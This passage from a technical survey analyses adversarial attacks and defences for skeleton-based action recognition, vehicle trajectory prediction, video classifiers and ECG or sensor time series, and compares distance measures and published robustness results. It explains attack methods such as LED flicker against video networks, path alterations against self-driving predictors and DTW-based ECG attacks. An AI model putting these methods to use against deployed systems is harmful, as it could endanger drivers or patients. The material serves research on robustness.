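These parameters belong to several small two-layer networks that BEAT attaches to the original classifier, which it leaves unchanged. Each network computes a correction from the classifier's output scores. BEAT adds each correction to the original scores and averages the resulting predictions. The training again uses random sampling, this time over the parameters, to obtain several different networks instead of one best network. Wang and colleagues attach five networks by default. Training them on NTU60 for MS-G3D, a classifier that treats the skeleton as a graph of joints and bones, took 72 hours, compared with 170 hours for TRADES,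 a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on originals against stability under attack.

This is the model that, according to Wang and Diao, includes adversarial training and randomised smoothing as special cases for suitable choices of d.

Their argument is right about the region that each defence covers but not about what the defence does there. Adversarial training searches for the x̃ on which the classifier does worst. The exponent above contains +g(x̃)[y], so BEAT's sampler favours inputs that the classifier already scores highly for the correct label. Smoothing samples its noise independently of the classifier. The choice of d can reproduce the shape of the perturbations, but it cannot by itself turn one procedure into another.

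### BEAT's results

Wang and colleagues attacked four classifiers on three datasets with 1,000 steps of SMART, and with CIASA for 1,000 steps on the smallest dataset and 100 on the other two. On NTU60 the results were:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, undefended → BEAT | SMART success, undefended → BEAT | CIASA success, undefended → BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 76.81% → 76.45% | 100% → 62.99% | 99.36% → 71.28% |
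| CTR-GCN | 82.90% → 82.77% | 100% → 73.16% | 100% → 62.85% |
| SGN | 86.22% → 86.07% | 100% → 40.10% | 97.36% → 34.31% |
| MS-G3D | 89.36% → 88.78% | 99.67% → 32.31% | 97.72% → 34.21% |

Wang and Diao report this kind of result as accuracy under attack. For MS-G3D under SMART they give 60.1%, which is the share of recordings the model classified correctly before the attack (88.78%) multiplied by the share of those it still classified correctly under attack (67.69%). They also compared their defence with a newer method called RAT, a randomised form of adversarial training. RAT did better in 3 of 24 comparisons, but on NTU60 its accuracy for MS-G3D under SMART was only 1.8%.

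The older defences did even worse against SMART, which still succeeded 99.96% of the time on MS-G3D trained with TRADES. But Wang and colleagues trained these defences with a budget of only 0.005 and 20-step attacks, then tested them with 1,000-step attacks. Raising the TRADES budget towards 0.05 made the model more robust but lowered its clean accuracy. The gap between TRADES and BEAT was also much narrower against CIASA, which succeeded 48.52% of the time with TRADES and 34.21% with BEAT.

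### How much of this is due to d?

An experiment on SGN varied the number of attached networks. "Bayesian TRADES" here means TRADES with the same kind of attached networks but without BEAT's model of altered recordings.

| Attached networks | SMART success against BEAT | SMART success against Bayesian TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.39% | 97.40% |
| 3 | 57.13% | 80.37% |
| 5 | 40.10% | 59.03% |
| 7 | 27.40% | 48.97% |

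With one attached network, BEAT already used its full distance, yet the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 96.39%. Most of the improvement came from adding networks while d stayed the same. The choice of d could explain more of the 19-point gap between the two methods at five networks, but they also differ in other ways, including how they choose altered recordings and whether they model the original data. Wang and colleagues did not test BEAT with plain ℓ2 in place of its distance, which would show how much d contributes.

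Judging by the published settings, such a run might have changed little. The distance does not depend on the parameters of the attached networks, so it drops out of the gradient in the third training step. It can affect only sampling, where it pulls x̃ back towards the original. The pull in one step is (ε²/2) · λ times the slope of d, where ε is the sampler's step size, not a budget. With the default values of ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the multiplier is 5 × 10⁻⁸, while the random noise added in the same step has a standard deviation of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The slope of d would have to be about 1,000 for the pull to match the noise, but it is normally tiny because d is an average over all frames and joints. For the alternating wrist, with coordinates in metres, 60 frames and 25 joints, the slope is about 0.0006. Unless the released code scales these terms differently, the sampler in this setting would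 produce nearly the same recordings without d.

Wang and colleagues found that the gradient of the loss, averaged over the attached networks, approaches zero as the number of networks grows, and they attribute part of the defence's robustness to this. This leaves gradient-based attacks little to follow, even if misleading inputs are still close by. To check for this problem, they used an adaptive version of SMART that averages gradients over several randomly altered copies of the input. Its success rate rose by at most 3.5 percentage points, but this is weak reassurance because averaging cannot restore a gradient that has already vanished.

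Better evidence came later from *TASAR* (2024), by Diao, Wu and colleagues, a group that includes two of BEAT's creators. It tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds altered inputs against their own model (a surrogate) and sends them to the protected one. The attacks could change inputs by up to 0.01 under ℓ∞ and ran for 200 steps. With an ordinary MS-G3D as the surrogate, SMART fooled the BEAT-protected MS-G3D on NTU60 in 79.68% of cases, a general-purpose attack in 97.54% and the paper's new attack in 100%. SMART reached 98.75% in a similar test in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2024).

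An attacker who ignored the defence therefore succeeded far more often than one who could read it, whose success rate was 32.31%. The two tests had different limits, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but this pattern is a standard warning sign that a defence is hiding its gradient. It also fits BEAT's design, which leaves the original classifier intact behind the attached networks, so anyone with a copy of that classifier can attack it directly. People who use a publicly shared classifier should assume that attackers have it too.

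The same transfer attacks fooled a TRADES-protected MS-G3D only 7% to 15% of the time. The difference from BEAT is partly due to how similar the surrogate was to its target, since TRADES retrains the whole classifier and BEAT does not. When Diao and colleagues used ST-GCN as the surrogate, SMART fooled the BEAT-protected MS-G3D in under 5% of cases, but their own attack fooled it in 52.34%.

Knowledge of how bodies move can also help the attacker, though not consistently. Diao and colleagues estimate how each frame depends on the two before it and use this to add velocity and acceleration information to the attack's gradient. On NTU60, with ST-GCN as the surrogate, this raised the success rate against an undefended MS-G3D from 60.18% to 70.13%, according to the earlier paper. On the larger NTU120, it lowered the rate from 24.46% to 14.48%.

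### Measuring quality when every attack succeeds

BASAR is a black-box attack that needs only the label the model returns. It queries the model many times to find an input near natural movement that the model misclassifies. Given enough queries, it always succeeds, so its success rate cannot distinguish between defences. Wang and colleagues instead measure how much the attack had to distort the recording, using the average ℓ2 deviation in joint positions, the deviation in acceleration, the percentage error in bone length and the share of altered recordings that still count as natural movement.

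BEAT usually made the damage worse, though often only a little. For MS-G3D on NTU60, the average position deviation stayed at 0.09, the acceleration deviation rose from 0.03 to 0.04 and the bone-length error rose from 8.9% to 11.0%. The effect was clearer among the worst cases. On NTU120, the share of altered recordings with bone-length errors of at least 15% rose from 6.3% to 23.2%. Wang and colleagues set this threshold separately for each classifier and dataset, where they thought the difference became noticeable.

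BEAT's distance is also based mainly on position, acceleration and bone length. An improvement on these measures shows that the attack had to change the motion more by the defence's own standard, but only people can judge whether that standard matches what they see. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* recruited 50 viewers for its tests of BASAR. One test compared how natural altered motions looked when they stayed within the limits of natural movement and when they did not. Of the viewers, 86% were under 30, 88% were men and about a quarter had done research on action recognition or adversarial attacks. People who observe movement professionally, such as physiotherapists, might be more likely to notice the alterations.

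### Naturalness without the original

All the distances so far compare x̃ with x, but someone monitoring a camera feed never sees x and can only judge whether the movement looks natural. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* bases both an attack and a measure on what this observer can judge.

The attack uses a diffusion model, a network that learns what natural movement looks like by learning to remove noise from recordings. At each iteration, the attack adds noise to the original and to the current altered version. It then denoises both by one step, the original under the correct label and the altered version under a randomly chosen wrong label, and moves the altered version by the difference. It stops when the classifier's output changes. The attack never uses the classifier's gradient and sets no explicit limit on d(x, x̃).

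The new measure is the average fourth derivative of joint position J(t) over a recording of length T:

$$\text{naturalness}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \frac{d^4J(t)}{dt^4}\,dt$$

Lower values are considered better because muscles are assumed to switch on and off smoothly. The wrist that alternates by 2 cm has a fourth difference of 32 cm, so the measure is very sensitive to jitter. As printed, the formula lets positive and negative values cancel, and the integral depends only on the third derivative at the start and end of the recording. The calculation presumably uses magnitudes instead.

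On 100STYLE, a clean motion-capture dataset of 100 styles of movement, the researchers attacked four recent classifiers protected by randomised smoothing. The new attack succeeded every time, with an average naturalness score of 16.39 (lower is better), while SMART succeeded 34.23% of the time and scored 111.31. SMART did worse partly because of the random noise in the defence. When the researchers adapted it to average over that noise, its success rate against one classifier rose from 42.65% to 81.00%, but its naturalness score worsened from 97.73 to 341.36.

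Against the classifier SkateFormer, SMART did better than the new attack on two measures, causing less variation in bone length (1.60 against 2.99) and less sliding of the feet along the ground. Because the NTU60 recordings are noisy, the new measure of naturalness also failed to distinguish between the attacks on that dataset, with all five scoring between 396 and 413.

Dropping the original also creates a more basic problem. The diffusion step pushes a recording towards a different action, so a successful attack may sometimes produce natural footage of that other action, and the classifier's new answer would then be correct. In the user study, volunteers saw a mix of original and altered motions from the same class and picked out the ones they thought had been attacked. They picked the new attack's motions least often. A motion that had plainly become a different action might have stood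 out in such a batch, but the task did not ask people to name the action. A defender using such a naturalness measure should also check that viewers still give the altered motion its original label.

### Vehicle paths

A self-driving car predicts where nearby vehicles will go from the last few seconds of their positions. A vehicle has no bones, but its engine, brakes and tyres limit it much as muscles limit a body, and position error again misses the difference between possible and impossible changes. Suppose the system records a car's position every half second and an attacker may move each position sideways by up to 1 m:

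- A constant shift of 1 m adds no acceleration. The car is simply driving elsewhere in its lane.
- A smooth weave of 1 m to either side, repeated every four seconds, adds a peak sideways acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, which a driver can manage.
- A jump from +1 m to −1 m and back at successive positions implies 16 metres per second squared, more than ordinary road tyres can deliver.

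All three changes have an ℓ∞ size of 1 m, so a limit on position alone cannot distinguish them. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) therefore also limited speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes, using the range found in real driving data. Within those limits, their attack raised prediction error by more than 150% across three models and three datasets. They also tried smoothing the recorded paths as a defence, which makes sense against jitter but would do little against a slow weave.

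Hard limits work better than a penalty like BEAT's when the attacker has to drive the altered path in a real car, because several seconds of careful driving cannot make up for one impossible swerve. An attacker who tampers with the recorded positions instead only needs to get past whatever plausibility check the system runs.

Limits on speed and acceleration alone would still let a parked car slide sideways. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by altering the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions. A model of the vehicle's motion then computes the path, so the modelled car could follow every altered path. Similarly, for a body, one can alter the joint angles and compute the hand's position from fixed bone lengths. The *AdvDO* attack still raised prediction error by more than 50%.

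Path prediction also needs a stricter definition of the right answer, because a vehicle's future path depends directly on its latest position, speed and heading, whereas an action label stays the same under many small changes. If an alteration makes the car 1 metre per second faster at the end of the recording, and the car holds that speed, it will be 5 metres farther along after five seconds, so a prediction that includes those 5 metres is correct. The limits on alterations should therefore be tightest for the last few positions and can be looser for the earlier ones.

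## Video: pixels, frames and flicker

A distance between skeleton recordings can refer to named parts such as a forearm or a hip, but a video clip has only pixels. Researchers often shrink a clip to 40 frames of 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values each, or about 1.5 million numbers. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms treat these numbers as one long list, so they ignore how a change spreads over the frames and how it moves. Viewers, however, easily tell a single flash from a faint haze over the whole clip, or a steady tint from a flicker.

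### Counting frames with the ℓ2,1 norm

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, used a norm that depends on how many frames a change touches. It takes the Euclidean length of the change within each frame t and adds up these lengths:

$$\|\tilde{x}-x\|_{2,1}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\tilde{x}_t-x_t\|_2$$

Two changes with the same total energy can then have different sizes:

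| Change | ℓ2 | ℓ2,1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size 1 in one frame | 1 | 1 |
| Size 0.5 in each of four frames | √(4 × 0.5²) = 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |

If the change covers all 40 frames evenly, its ℓ2,1 size is √40 (about 6.3) times its ℓ2 size. An attack that minimises ℓ2,1 therefore tends to concentrate the change in a few frames. The norm doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a change to four neighbouring frames has the same size as the same change to four scattered ones.

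The attack was white-box, and its targets were action-recognition networks with a recurrent layer, which carries a memory of earlier frames forward. With the ℓ2,1 penalty, the change faded almost to zero by the end of the clip, yet the network still mislabelled the nearly clean final frames because the earlier ones had corrupted its memory. A version of the network that simply averaged its frames was harder to fool. Wei and colleagues then restricted the attack to the first few frames of each 40-frame clip:

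| Altered frames | Attack success rate | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Altering one frame instead of 40 raised the mean change 28-fold but lowered the success rate. Altering fewer frames therefore doesn't necessarily make a change harder to see. Wei and colleagues say the altered frames look the same as the originals, but they illustrate this with still images, which can't show how a one-frame change looks in motion.

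Sparse changes also have drawbacks for an attacker. Many large video-language models process only a sample of the frames and may skip the altered ones. *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) reports that a sparsity penalty made alterations less effective against models other than the one used to build them. The ℓ2,1 norm makes most sense when the attacker's effort grows with the number of frames altered, for example because they have to retouch frames one at a time.

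### Thickness and roughness

In an attack by Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, every pixel of a frame shifts by the same amount of red, green and blue, and the shift varies from frame to frame. A clip of T frames then needs only 3T numbers, which the researchers call δ. They report two sizes for it:

$$\text{thickness}=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}|\delta_{t,c}|,\qquad \text{roughness}=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}|\delta_{t+1,c}-\delta_{t,c}|$$

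Here c runs over the three colours, and the first and last frames count as neighbours. Thickness measures how far the colours move from the original, and roughness measures how much that shift changes between frames, which viewers see as flicker. Both are percentages of the full pixel range.

The next table applies them to three brightness changes in a 40-frame clip. All three have the same ℓ2,1 size, because ℓ2,1 is proportional to thickness for a uniform grey shift.

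| Brightness change | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| +1% in every frame | 1% | 0% |
| +1% and −1% in alternate frames | 1% | 2% |
| +40% in a single frame | 1% | 2% |

Roughness separates the steady change from the other two, but it does not distinguish a faint flicker from a violent flash. The penalty that the attack minimises is 20 squared percentage points for the flicker and 320 for the flash. It adds the squared differences between frames to the squared second differences, much as BEAT does for joints.

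To compare thickness and roughness as measures of size, Pony and colleagues attacked one juggling video twice. Minimising thickness gave 2.97% thickness and 4.84% roughness, while minimising roughness gave 7.45% thickness and 2.20% roughness. They found the second version less noticeable, although it changed the colours two and a half times as much. The comparison is mainly an illustration, because it rests on their own judgement of one clip, chosen for being hard to attack.

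Flicker patterns tailored to each video fooled the I3D network every time, with an average thickness of 1.0% and roughness of 0.83%. A single pattern for all videos succeeded 93% of the time but needed a thickness and roughness of about 15% each. The researchers also carried out the attack in a real room with a coloured LED bulb. Thickness and roughness are suitable measures for an attacker who controls only the lighting and so can't draw detail on individual frames.

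Other attackers may produce flicker because it confuses the model. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes an attack designed to make the model's features differ between neighbouring frames, on the theory that video models rely on smooth transitions.

### Following the motion with optical flow

Roughness compares the same position in successive frames. This works for a uniform shift of colour, but a pattern that stays still while the scene moves behind it has a roughness of zero and looks like dirt on the lens. The warping error can detect such a pattern. It takes three steps:

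1. Estimate the optical flow, which says where each pixel in one frame has moved to in the next.
2. Use the flow to warp the earlier frame so that it lines up with the later one.
3. Average the remaining differences, leaving out areas that have become hidden or newly visible.

Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureFool*, compare each frame of the altered video both with its predecessor and with the first frame:

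$$\text{TI}=\frac{1}{2(T-1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\big[E(\tilde{x}_t,\tilde{x}_1)+E(\tilde{x}_t,\tilde{x}_{t-1})\big]$$

E is the average absolute difference after warping, and TI stands for temporal inconsistency. The attack adds the same pattern to every frame, so its roughness is close to zero at any strength. Yet the warping error on one dataset rose from 2.0 to 10.6 as the pattern got stronger.

The original x does not appear in this formula, so TI is not a distance between x and x̃. An unaltered clip also has some warping error, caused by changing light and mistakes in the flow estimate, and a clip whose colours have all changed steadily can score as well as the original. A defender who has the original can compute the flow from it and warp only the difference between the two videos. With δₜ = x̃ₜ − xₜ and Wₜ for the warp from frame t − 1 to frame t, this gives

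$$d_{\text{flow}}(x,\tilde{x})=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|\delta_t-W_t\delta_{t-1}\|_1$$

An unaltered clip now scores exactly zero, and so does a pattern that moves with an object, like a print on a shirt. A steady change of colour also scores zero, so the defender still has to limit the size of δ separately.

### SSIM, LPIPS and VMAF

The other common video scores started out as, or build on, measures of image quality:

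| Score | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM (1 means identical) | Brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of matching frames | Motion and the order of frames |
| LPIPS (0 means identical) | Features that an image-recognition network extracts from matching frames | Motion and the order of frames |
| VMAF (up to 100) | Several measures of picture detail, combined by a model fitted to viewers' ratings | Changes of colour alone, and most flicker |

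Researchers usually compute SSIM and LPIPS for each frame and average over the clip. If 39 of 40 frames are perfect and one is ruined, with an SSIM of 0.2, the average is still 0.98. Reporting the worst frame's score as well would reveal the ruined frame. Adversarial inputs can also fool the network that LPIPS uses.

Netflix developed VMAF to judge compressed video. One of its inputs measures motion in the original video, because viewers overlook more damage in fast scenes, but VMAF doesn't check whether the altered video moves in the same way. It also relies on viewers' ratings of clips damaged by compression and rescaling, and that damage may look quite different from the changes made by an attack.

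Scores that leave out motion can rank attacks differently from scores that include it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ReToMe-VA*, ran several image attacks frame by frame on 400 videos and compared them with their own attack, which uses a diffusion model and shares information between frames. Lower is better in both columns:

| Attack | LPIPS | Warping error |
|---|---|---|
| tAdv (changes texture) | 0.08 | 57.5 |
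| ReToMe-VA | 0.10 | 58.7 |
| ACE (filters colours) | 0.13 | 85.0 |
| cAdv (recolours the image) | 0.20 | 67.6 |
| ACA (regenerates the image) | 0.24 | 69.0 |

ACE ranks ahead of cAdv and ACA on LPIPS but last on warping error, probably because it chooses a new colour filter for every frame. Each frame looks acceptable, but the colours jump between frames. If LPIPS were the only limit, an attacker could produce a clip that looks fine in every still but flickers when played.

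Few researchers have checked such scores with people watching actual clips. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) describes one such test. Its method alters videos so that any deepfake later made from them shows purple blotches, using LPIPS over the whole video and adapting the strength of the change to the motion. Forty viewers called 3.26% of the altered videos suspicious or fake, compared with 0.8% of the untouched ones. This test is lenient, because a viewer can notice a slight shimmer without thinking the video is fake. The side-by-side comparison used for altered body movements would be stricter.

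### Why a success rate needs a distance

The attack by Tang and colleagues shows how much a success rate depends on the size of the change. It takes a video from any source, finds the frame with the most motion and asks a public network which pixels in it matter most. The resulting pattern, multiplied by a strength α, goes onto every frame of the target video. The attacker never has to query the target model. On C3D, an older action-recognition network, and 100 videos from the Kinetics-400 dataset, the results were:

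| Strength α | Success rate | SSIM | Warping error | Typical pixel change (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 0.92 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.89 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 0.51 | 6.0 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 0.39 | 10.6 | 72 |

The last column gives approximate root-mean-square changes, converted from the published signal-to-noise ratios. Success rates of 29% and 95% are both correct for FeatureFool against the same model. Tang and colleagues chose α = 0.4 for their main results and, based on scores like these, describe the altered videos as barely perceptible.

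The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. In this setting, an attack that overlays scrolling viewer comments on the picture succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 70% for FeatureFool. But it also degraded the picture more, with an SSIM of 0.85, so the success rates don't show which attack would succeed more often at equal SSIM.

Attacks with equal success rates can alter a video by very different amounts. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) compares two black-box attacks that each fooled the TSN network on 96% of videos from the HMDB-51 dataset. The older attack changed pixels by 3.52 on average and needed 2,198 queries, while the new one changed them by 0.68 and needed 433. However, mean absolute change stays low even when an attack strongly changes a small patch, and the new attack works on small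 patches.

### VCR-Bench

*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) combines 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences in one test system. It records mean squared error, a signal-to-noise ratio derived from it, SSIM, LPIPS, VMAF and DISTS, another image distance based on network features. The main tests use 100 videos from Kinetics-400, and white-box attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

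The published table covers 19 of the models and averages over the attacks. Which model's attacked videos look closest to the originals depends on the score:

| Score | Mildest changes | Most severe changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | MViTv2 | TAdaFormer |
| SSIM | MViTv2 | ILA |
| LPIPS | ONE-PEACE | TANet |
| VMAF | UniFormer | TimeSformer |

Some models' ranks change a lot depending on the metric. The attacks on AMD are the fourth mildest of the 19 by SSIM but the fifteenth by VMAF, while those on C2D are thirteenth by SSIM and second by VMAF. Small differences in rank mean little with only 100 videos (the best two VMAF scores are 97.52 and 97.44), but changes of eleven places are harder to dismiss.

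These rankings, though, are of damage to the videos, not robustness. TAdaFormer is the most robust by attack success rate, at 49.5%. It also has the largest mean squared error, which Plinskiy and colleagues take to mean that attackers have to make more visible changes to fool it. All the models faced the same pixel limit in the white-box attacks, so someone would have to rerun them with the same LPIPS or VMAF limit for every attack to find out whether TAdaFormer would still come first.

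Two variants of one attack differ even more. With no defence, the variant labelled LPIPS succeeded 93.0% of the time and the one labelled DISTS 12.6%. The choice of distance may explain much of this gap, but so could the weight each variant gives to its distance.

All ten defences process the video before it reaches the classifier, for example by blurring, cropping or compressing it, and none is adversarial training. Shuffling the frames lowered the success rate of I-FGSM, a repeated version of the panda attack, only from 93.0% to 92.8%. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the frames, FeatureFool's success rate against C3D fell only from 70% to 62%. Shuffling cannot remove an alteration that is present in every frame. Cropping and resizing cut one attack's success rate from 87.5% to 24.5% but left the LPIPS variant's at 87.7%.

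### Training against one kind of alteration or several

Adversarial training for video usually starts from the same pixel limits as for photographs. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, tested how well it carries over to other kinds of change. They used four perturbation sets on frames of 112 × 112 pixels:

| Alteration | Limit in each frame | Share of pixels |
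|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4/255 in every pixel value | 100% |
| Rectangle | 30 × 30 pixels, any colours | 7% |
| Border | 10 pixels wide, any colours | 33% |
| Scattered pixels | 100 pixels, any colours | 0.8% |

No single ℓ2 budget can replace all four. A budget large enough to allow any rectangle would also allow a change of 68/255 in every pixel of the frame, which is 17 times the noise limit.

The next table gives the accuracy of one network on UCF-101, a dataset of 101 human actions. The last column is the share of videos that it classified correctly both unaltered and under all four attacks.

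| Training | Unaltered | Noise | Rectangle | Border | Scattered | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
| Rectangles | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| Noise and rectangles, losses combined | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| Noise and rectangles, MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

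Training on noise also helped against scattered pixels, and training on rectangles helped against borders, but neither helped much against the other group of attacks. A defender who reported only the 49.0% and 67.1% figures would miss that the same model almost always fails when someone adds a decorated border.

Training on both noise-like changes and solid patches with a combined loss, one of several ways to combine distances, gave more even protection but lowered accuracy on unaltered videos by 20 points. Lo and Patel's own method, MultiBN, lowered it by 15. It keeps separate normalisation layers (which rescale the network's internal signals) for unaltered videos, noise-like changes and solid patches. A second network predicts the type of change and selects the matching layers.

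Lo and Patel also tested attacks that try to fool that second network as well, and found them less effective than the standard attack. But their attacks normally took only five steps. The combined protection was also much weaker on HMDB-51, where MultiBN classified only 5.0% of videos correctly in all five versions and its accuracy on unaltered videos fell from 65.1% to 51.1%.

### A frequency-based method

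Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, tried to reduce both the loss of accuracy and the long training time. Their method, VFAT-WS, separates each frame into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail. It then combines the blurred version with fine detail from a few frames away, so that the model learns not to rely on fine detail, where they think adversarial noise tends to sit. A one-step attack alters the combined frames, and training rewards the model for giving similar answers to mildly and strongly altered versions.

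Despite its title, the paper still limits perturbations by ℓ∞ distance on pixels, not by frequency. The limit is 8/255, now measured from a clip whose fine detail has already changed. The table shows accuracy on UCF-101 for unaltered videos and under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Network and training | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 10/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Training time |
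|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, ordinary | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% | – |
| 3D ResNet-18, adversarial | 42.5% | 30.4% | 24.5% | 102 min |
| 3D ResNet-18, VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 40 min |
| Video Swin, ordinary | 59.9% | 3.3% | 2.0% | – |
| Video Swin, adversarial | 40.2% | 27.1% | 22.1% | 372 min |
| Video Swin, VFAT-WS | 61.7% | 46.2% | 37.3% | 115 min |

On Video Swin, a newer type of network, VFAT-WS did slightly better on unaltered videos than ordinary training. Mixing up the fine detail gives the model more varied examples, which may help on a dataset this small, so the gain is not evidence that models can become robust without losing accuracy on unaltered videos. *FrameShield* (2025) reports the usual loss of accuracy for a detector of unusual events in video, and found that TRADES regained a little of it but made the detector less robust.

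In the VFAT-WS results, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 15.7% of unaltered HMDB-51 videos correctly, but 26.4% under a separate gradient attack. A proper worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker could always leave the video unaltered. The AutoAttack figures in the table do not have this fault, so they are safer to use.

The results also disagree with Lo and Patel's on whether training against noise protects against other changes. Here, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 35.4% of videos with altered rectangles and 24.4% of those with altered borders, compared with 5.0% and 0.6% for Lo and Patel's noise-trained model. The rectangle attack was probably weaker here, since the undefended model kept 15.3% accuracy against it, compared with 0.5% in the earlier tests. That does not explain the difference in the border results, because the border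 attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to about 1% in both studies. The networks and training budgets also differed, so a defender who expects borders or patches should test against them directly.

None of these training sets deals well with slow changes of light. The smoother of the two juggling attacks shifted pixels by 7.45% of their range on average, or about 19/255, more than twice the limit of 8/255. The usual set therefore excludes this change, which the attack's makers found hard to notice, but includes a full-strength flicker between +8/255 and −8/255. A defender worried about lighting could instead train on uniform colour shifts, with a generous limit on thickness and a tight one on roughness. The attack used in training would then search over only three numbers per frame, or 120 for a clip of 40 frames.

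## Sensor and medical signals: timing, shape and statistics

A heart monitor or a phone's motion sensor records far less than a camera, often a single number at each moment. Distances still misrepresent how much such recordings differ, mostly because of timing. For example, squared Euclidean distance can make a missing heartbeat a smaller change than an early one. Suppose a monitor records x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), where the 1 is a heartbeat. If the beat comes one sample earlier, the recording is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), at a squared distance of 2 from x. If the beat never comes, the recording is all zeros, at a squared distance of only 1.

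Dynamic time warping (DTW) reverses that order. It matches every sample of one series to one or more samples of the other, without letting matches cross, and adds up the differences between matched samples. To find the cheapest matching, one fills in a table whose entry C(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i samples of x with the first j samples of x̃:

$$C(i,j)=\min\{C(i-1,j-1),\;C(i,j-1),\;C(i-1,j)\}+|x_i-\tilde{x}_j|$$

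The three options in the braces are to move on in both series, to reuse the current sample of x, or to reuse the current sample of x̃. For the early heartbeat the table is as follows, with one cheapest alignment in bold:

| | x̃₁ = 0 | x̃₂ = 1 | x̃₃ = 0 | x̃₄ = 0 | x̃₅ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
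| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | **0** | **0** |

The DTW distance is the entry in the bottom right corner, which is 0. The distance to the flat line is 1, because DTW has to match the heartbeat to a zero at least once.

### Attacking under a DTW limit

Two series of five samples have 321 possible alignments, and dynamic time warping (DTW) finds the best one using a table of 25 entries. But a 30-second electrocardiogram (ECG) at 300 samples a second has 9,000 samples, so its table has 81 million entries, and an attack has to refill it after every step because the best alignment keeps changing. DTW also has no gradient at the points where the best alignment switches. A variant, Soft-DTW, smooths out those points but still needs the whole table. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) timed Soft-DTW at 12.28 seconds per attack step, compared with 0.05 seconds for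 ℓ2, so altering one recording over 300 steps would take about an hour.

Belkhouja and colleagues avoid the table by measuring the distance along one fixed, randomly chosen alignment P, which can only overestimate DTW. Their attack, DTW-AR, works like this:

1. Draw a random alignment P and start with x̃ = x.
2. Compute a loss with three parts. One falls as the network's score for the attacker's chosen label rises, until that score leads all others by 5. Another adds α₁ times the distance along P. The last subtracts α₂ times the ordinary sample-by-sample distance.
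3. Move x̃ a small step down the slope of this loss, and repeat up to 5,000 times.
4. Keep the version with the lowest distance terms.

The subtraction is unusual because it rewards the attack for increasing the Euclidean distance from x. Belkhouja and colleagues want to find altered inputs that Euclidean attacks would miss, and they set both weights to 0.5. Different alignments lead to different altered inputs. Across five datasets, at least 87% of the altered inputs produced from a given recording differed from all the others, which gives a defender more variety to train on.

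They also claim that the shortcut loses nothing because the random alignment ends up being the best one for the x̃ it produces, but that isn't true in general. Take x = (0, 0, 1) and an alignment that matches x₁ to both x̃₁ and x̃₂, and x₂ and x₃ to x̃₃. With squared differences, the closest x̃ along this alignment is (0, 0, 0.5), at a distance of 0.5. Matching the same two series sample by sample gives a distance of only 0.25. Because the shortcut overestimates the distance, the attack still stays within its limit, but it may change the input less than the limit allows. In a test on ECG200, a small set of single heartbeats, the random and best alignments did converge on average.

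DTW-AR fooled an undefended network every time when it had access to the network's internals. As with the video attacks, that success rate means little without the distance between the original and altered inputs. The published algorithm makes the distance terms small, but it doesn't take a budget as an input or enforce a limit.

For training, the next table compares networks trained on DTW-AR's altered recordings with networks trained on randomly stretched ones. The figures are accuracies.

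| Dataset | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, DTW-AR training | DTW-AR attacks, random stretching | DTW-AR attacks, DTW-AR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40% | 42% | 29% | 82% |
| Epilepsy | 95% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| ERing | 94% | 96% | 43% | 99% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 75% | 20% | 96% |
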